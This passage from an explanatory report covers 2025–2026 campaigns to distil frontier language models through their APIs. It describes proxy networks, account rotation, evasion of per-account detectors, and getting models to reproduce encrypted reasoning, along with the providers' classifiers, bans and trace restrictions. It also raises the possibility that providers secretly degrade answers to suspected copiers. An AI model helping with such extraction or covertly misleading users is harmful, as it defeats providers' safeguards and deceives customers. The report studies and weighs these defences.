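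Neither study tests parameter encryption or ensembles. Encryption protects the model file, so experiments in which every copier works through an API cannot measure its effect. Omitting ensembles leaves a bigger gap, because they are meant to stop copying through an API, and nearly all the evidence for them still comes from image classifiers.

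## Copying at industrial scale and the providers' response, 2025–2026

In most of the laboratory tests, the copiers sent 1,000 to 10,000 queries. In 2026, American AI companies began to publish figures for real campaigns, the largest of which involved 28.8 million exchanges across almost 25,000 accounts.

OpenAI was the first to complain, telling the Financial Times in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, that it had seen signs of distillation and suspected DeepSeek. It gave no numbers. In February 2026 it took the complaint to Congress in a memo quoted in The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*. OpenAI accepted that distillation has legitimate uses, but said it does not let anyone use its outputs to build "imitation frontier AI models". At about the same time, Google reported frequent attempts to clone Gemini by commercially motivated actors, whom it did not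 name.

Anthropic named three companies on 23 February 2026 and a fourth, Alibaba, in a June letter to two senators. Reuters saw the letter, and AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) describes it.

| Company accused | Anthropic's report | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | over 150,000 | about 24,000 for all three companies |
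| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | over 3.4 million | |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | over 13 million | |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 |

The Alibaba campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, so the average account sent about 26 messages a day. A busy programmer could easily send more. Limits on each account would have done little to stop the copying, and a detector such as PRADA, which examines one customer's queries at a time, might not have flagged any of the accounts.

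Anthropic looked for patterns across accounts. It does not sell access to Claude in China, so the copiers used proxy services that resell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' prompts with those of unrelated customers. The copying became visible when hundreds of accounts sent variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

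Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, payment and request records, and in some cases what other companies had seen on their own platforms. Some of the records matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The evidence Anthropic described did not include watermarks. Its records are probably better evidence of who did the copying than a watermark, which can't show who collected the text. But Anthropic did not publish them, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

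### The September advisory

Anthropic said in a September 2026 threat report that distillation had greatly helped overseas laboratories keep up with American ones, and that Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, had distilled the cyber abilities of leading American models.

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) took the same view in a joint advisory that month. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", bulk purchases of premium subscriptions for teams of developers to share, and software that switches to another route as soon as a provider blocks one.

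They recommend that American AI companies take three steps at once:

1. Detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, including new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage.
2. Subtly alter the responses to suspected copiers, so that the copying pays less.
3. Share intelligence with other model providers, cloud platforms and resellers, because a campaign spread over several of them may look harmless to each.

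The agencies were less careful about dates in the advisory. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. Most of them came out after R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek updated both models later that year, which could explain some of the list, but the list also includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025, after the alleged period. The list can't be an accurate account of how the original R1 was made, though the agencies may well have good evidence of copying by DeepSeek.

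### Replies and doubts

DeepSeek answered OpenAI's accusation in September 2025, when *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper. The company said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages in its base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Such accidental exposure makes a positive watermark test hard to interpret. Alibaba did not immediately reply to Reuters about Anthropic's letter. By July 2026 the dispute had turned to possible penalties, and the state newspaper China Daily reported a warning to Washington in *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026).

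Independent specialists mostly accept that the copying happened but disagree about how much it mattered. Toner (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told a Senate committee in April that there was strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies, but it was far from the only factor. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urged policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before restricting anything. The three agencies, by contrast, call distillation the "critical core" of the accused companies' development.

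The published numbers don't show how much the copying helped the accused companies. DeepSeek, the most famous of them, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges in Anthropic's February report. That is little text for training a model, but even a small amount can be valuable if it is well chosen. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a marking scheme, and it could use those grades as rewards when training its own model with reinforcement learning. Anthropic also competes with these companies, and it used the report to argue for restricting their access to chips.

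### Hiding the reasoning

Providers had begun to hide their models' reasoning well before these reports. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, showed customers only a summary of its reasoning, partly, OpenAI said, for competitive advantage. DeepSeek published R1's reasoning in full. Anthropic did the same with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then switched to summaries with Claude 4 in May 2025. Google made the same change to Gemini that month, which annoyed developers who had used the full traces to find mistakes.

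A summary of a model's reasoning lets a customer follow the main steps but leaves out much of the text that a student model would learn from. Anthropic tested how much difference this makes, Xu Chao (许超) reported in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from open-source projects. A student trained on summaries scored 71.8%, solving 43 fewer problems.

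How much protection summarising gives depends on the student's starting score. If the student started at 70%, the full reasoning added 10.4 points and the summaries only 1.8, so summarising removed most of the benefit. If it started at 40%, the summaries still gave it 31.8 of the possible 40.4 points. Either way, the student trained on summaries solves about 72% of these problems, which makes it a useful product. The result covers only programming. *DistillGuard* found a much larger effect in mathematics when it removed the reasoning altogether, though faulty answers probably account for part of that.

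OpenAI reports a similar comparison, according to O'Shei (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. Among student models learning coding and defensive security work, those trained on exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries, and they kept this advantage after a little reinforcement learning.

Hiding the reasoning is awkward because the model uses it again later. In a long conversation through Anthropic's API, the customer's software sends the whole history back with every request, and Claude works better if that history includes its earlier reasoning. Anthropic therefore sends the customer the full reasoning in an encrypted "thinking block", which the customer's software can store and return but can't read. Unlike the parameter encryption described earlier, this protects text the model wrote.

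OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports that, from early July 2026, operators nevertheless recovered protected reasoning by getting the company's models to reproduce it, without breaking the encryption.

### Anthropic's measures of October 2026

Anthropic described its response on 12 October in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). The first part restricts what customers can do with encrypted reasoning. According to Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking*, altering the earlier turns of a conversation is a common technique in distillation campaigns. The API now returns an error if a customer sends back a thinking block after changing any of the instructions, tools or messages that came before it.

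Honest developers also edit old messages. A programming assistant that has worked for hours may replace the first part of its history with a short summary, because the model can read only a limited amount of text at once. That edit causes an error under the new rule. The developer can switch to Anthropic's summarising tool, which keeps the most recent turns word for word, or tell the API to drop the affected blocks, in which case Claude continues without its earlier reasoning. Anthropic warns that dropping the blocks can greatly increase the number of tokens Claude writes, and recommends it only as a stopgap.

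The rule does not yet cover every customer:

| Claude model | API accounts opened before 31 August 2026 | Later accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | Covered | Covered |
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Not covered | Covered |

Anthropic first applied the rule to new accounts because it sees the most distillation there. It then extended the rule to all users of the two 5.2 models, which it released in November.

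Thinking blocks are also restricted by model and account. Older models can't read newer models' reasoning, which prevents a copier from taking a strong model's reasoning to one with weaker safeguards. On four of the models, a block can be used only by the account that created it or a linked account. An account here usually means a whole organisation, so colleagues can still share work. The API can also ignore reasoning from an account that is no longer in good standing, according to the developer documentation, also called *Preserved thinking*. A copier whose account Anthropic has closed therefore can't simply carry on from another one.

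The second part is a two-stage classifier, a separate program that checks for attempts to extract reasoning and blocks them. Anthropic says that it wrongly flags honest use less than 0.1% of the time, close to the rate for its safeguards against biological weapons. If that rate applied to individual requests, a provider handling 100 million honest requests a day could wrongly block up to 100,000 of them. On the same assumption, an automated task that made 200 requests would have up to an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent. The false-positive rate does not measure how many real attempts get through.

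The third part penalizes repeated attempts. An account that keeps trying gets tighter usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests that its safeguards block, if the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. Xu Chao reports that the company has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

### What the fall in extraction means

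Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that copiers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. The company calls the evidence early. It can count only the extraction it detects, so a copier who used a new method to evade detection would make the reduction look larger than it is.

A large fall in stolen tokens also may not greatly reduce what a student model learns. If every exchange in a campaign as big as Alibaba's had yielded a reasoning trace, a tenfold reduction would leave 2.9 million traces and a hundredfold reduction 288,000. DeepSeek trained its six student models on about 800,000 examples. A tenfold reduction, the lower end of Anthropic's range, could therefore leave a copier with plenty of material, while a hundredfold reduction, the upper end, would probably hinder copying. These figures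 exclude ordinary answers, program code and the grades that DeepSeek asked for, all of which customers still receive in readable form.

A rival falling behind would be better evidence that safeguards against distillation work, and there is one reported case. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 and missed the date. One person familiar with the matter said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. That explanation comes from a single anonymous source, and large models are often late for other reasons. Z.AI did not immediately comment. The same month, it released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs as well as models several times the size.

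The defences also cost Anthropic money, because copiers pay for their queries. The company says it has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic from copiers and given up "meaningful" revenue. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $10 million. Anthropic acknowledges that the lost revenue gives providers a reason to do nothing, and that copiers can move to a less protected model if other providers don't act.

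### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes a similar combination of model training, safeguards, detection and bans. The main difference for developers is that when they edit a conversation, OpenAI's API automatically drops the reasoning that followed the edited message and continues, whereas Anthropic's stops with an error unless the developer has chosen otherwise. OpenAI also trains its models to resist extraction and scans what the models send to outside tools for leaked reasoning.

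OpenAI measured its progress by attacking its own models. The table combines O'Shei's account with DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), an automatically written news summary that says the tests used six attacking models.

| What the attack tried to extract | Success rate before | Success rate after | Average attempts per success, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from earlier requests | 54.0% | 0.2% | about 2, then 500 |
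| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | about 4, then 111 |

OpenAI's figures are not comparable with Anthropic's, because OpenAI measured how often known attacks work in a test and Anthropic measured how much reasoning real copiers obtained. OpenAI's figures also don't show how well its defences would work against a method its testers hadn't thought of. They do show why bans and charges matter, since a copier with thousands of accounts can easily make 500 attempts if they are free and unmonitored. DoNews reports that OpenAI has banned between thousands and tens of thousands of accounts a week this year for distillation, which suggests that copiers have had little trouble opening new ones.

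Google has published less than the other two companies. In a February report, it described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning, and said its systems recognised the attack as it happened and protected the full reasoning traces. It gave no before-and-after figures comparable to theirs.

O'Shei objects to the whole approach. He argues that customers pay for reasoning tokens and that developers running automated agents need to read them, because they are often the first sign that an agent is about to do something destructive. Summaries only partly meet this need.

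### What account controls cannot reach

A copier can train on a model's answers to other people's prompts. The proxy services that resell access handle their customers' prompts and the answers, so they could keep and sell both. Users also publish conversations, as they did with ChatGPT in 2023. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the size of the trade in transcripts.

When someone sells a transcript, the provider has already answered the original customer, who may have been honest, and the buyer may have no account to close. Anthropic's restrictions on thinking blocks still help, because the reasoning in a resold transcript stays encrypted and a stranger's account can't make Claude use it, but the visible answers are as useful for training as if the buyer had requested them. A watermark is one of the few defences that stay with such text, although the earlier tests showed that it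 may not survive rewording or further training.

The agencies' second recommendation, to alter responses subtly, would not help with transcripts bought from honest customers either, since a provider would have no reason to alter the answers it gives them. Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation, but the measures it and OpenAI have since described publicly mostly withhold reasoning, block requests or close accounts. Altering answers may be more common than published accounts suggest, since a provider that did so secretly would have good reason not to disclose it.

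An honest customer wrongly suspected of copying may rely on a subtly worsened answer, whereas one whose request Anthropic blocks at least sees that something has gone wrong. According to the advisory, copiers use quality checks to detect altered answers, but ordinary customers are unlikely to run such checks.

### Laws and sanctions

American law has no obvious remedy for distillation. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that "theft" is the wrong word, because the copier never enters the provider's systems or downloads the parameters. Copyright can protect program code, but distillation doesn't copy the code, and LawAI opposes using copyright to create a property right in a model's outputs. The copiers broke the providers' terms of use, which gives a provider grounds to close their accounts, but a breach-of-contract suit is a weak threat against a foreign company that used false names.

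In April 2026 the White House promised to help companies defend themselves and to hold foreign copiers accountable. CNAS (2026), a Washington research group, reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 22 April. If enacted, the bill would direct the government to identify and punish those responsible.

The sanctions that critics expected were also slow to arrive. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese company on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, for distillation. Reuters reported in June that the Commerce Department was holding off on blacklisting DeepSeek to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. That month the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies, but that list is not a penalty for distillation, and Alibaba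 is contesting the designation. Commerce acted faster against Anthropic, restricting its newest models two days after the company wrote its letter about Alibaba. The department feared that Chinese military intelligence might use the models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled them worldwide.

The strongest measure in force by December 2026 is a licensing rule for chips. Since 19 November, data centres have needed a licence to use advanced American chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule doesn't prohibit distillation, but it can limit the computing power a copier needs to train a student model on the answers it has collected. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year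 or more if it loses its overseas computing power entirely. The rule could delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5 until 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the combined pressure from the chip rule and the providers' own defences. With both in place, it will be hard to tell how much of any further delay is due to the defences against distillation.
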